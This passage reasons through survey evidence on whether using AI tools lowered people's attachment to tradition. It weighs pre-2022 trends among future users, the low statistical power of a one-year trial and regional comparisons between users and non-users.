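Non-users might also have become more attached to tradition in reaction to AI, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. Non-users in high-use regions see more of AI, so such a reaction should have made their scores fall less than those of non-users elsewhere. Their scores fell 0.08 SD more, though some other regional change could have outweighed the reaction.

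The old surveys are the best place to start, because they already exist and could explain the largest difference. Suppose they show that future users' scores had fallen 0.30 SD more than other people's in the four years before ChatGPT. If that trend continued, it would explain all but 0.10 SD of the gap, or 0.025 SD a year. The one-year trial would fail to detect an effect that small more than nine times in ten, so its null result wouldn't rule one out. Direct use would then have had a small effect or none, and continuing the trial could show which.

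If the old surveys instead show no earlier divergence, direct use becomes a more plausible cause of the gap, though something that happened after 2022 could still have affected users more than non-users. Neither result would explain the 0.08 SD that users and non-users share. Researchers would need the comparisons between towns and regions to explain that part of the difference, and they should report it as unexplained until they have them.
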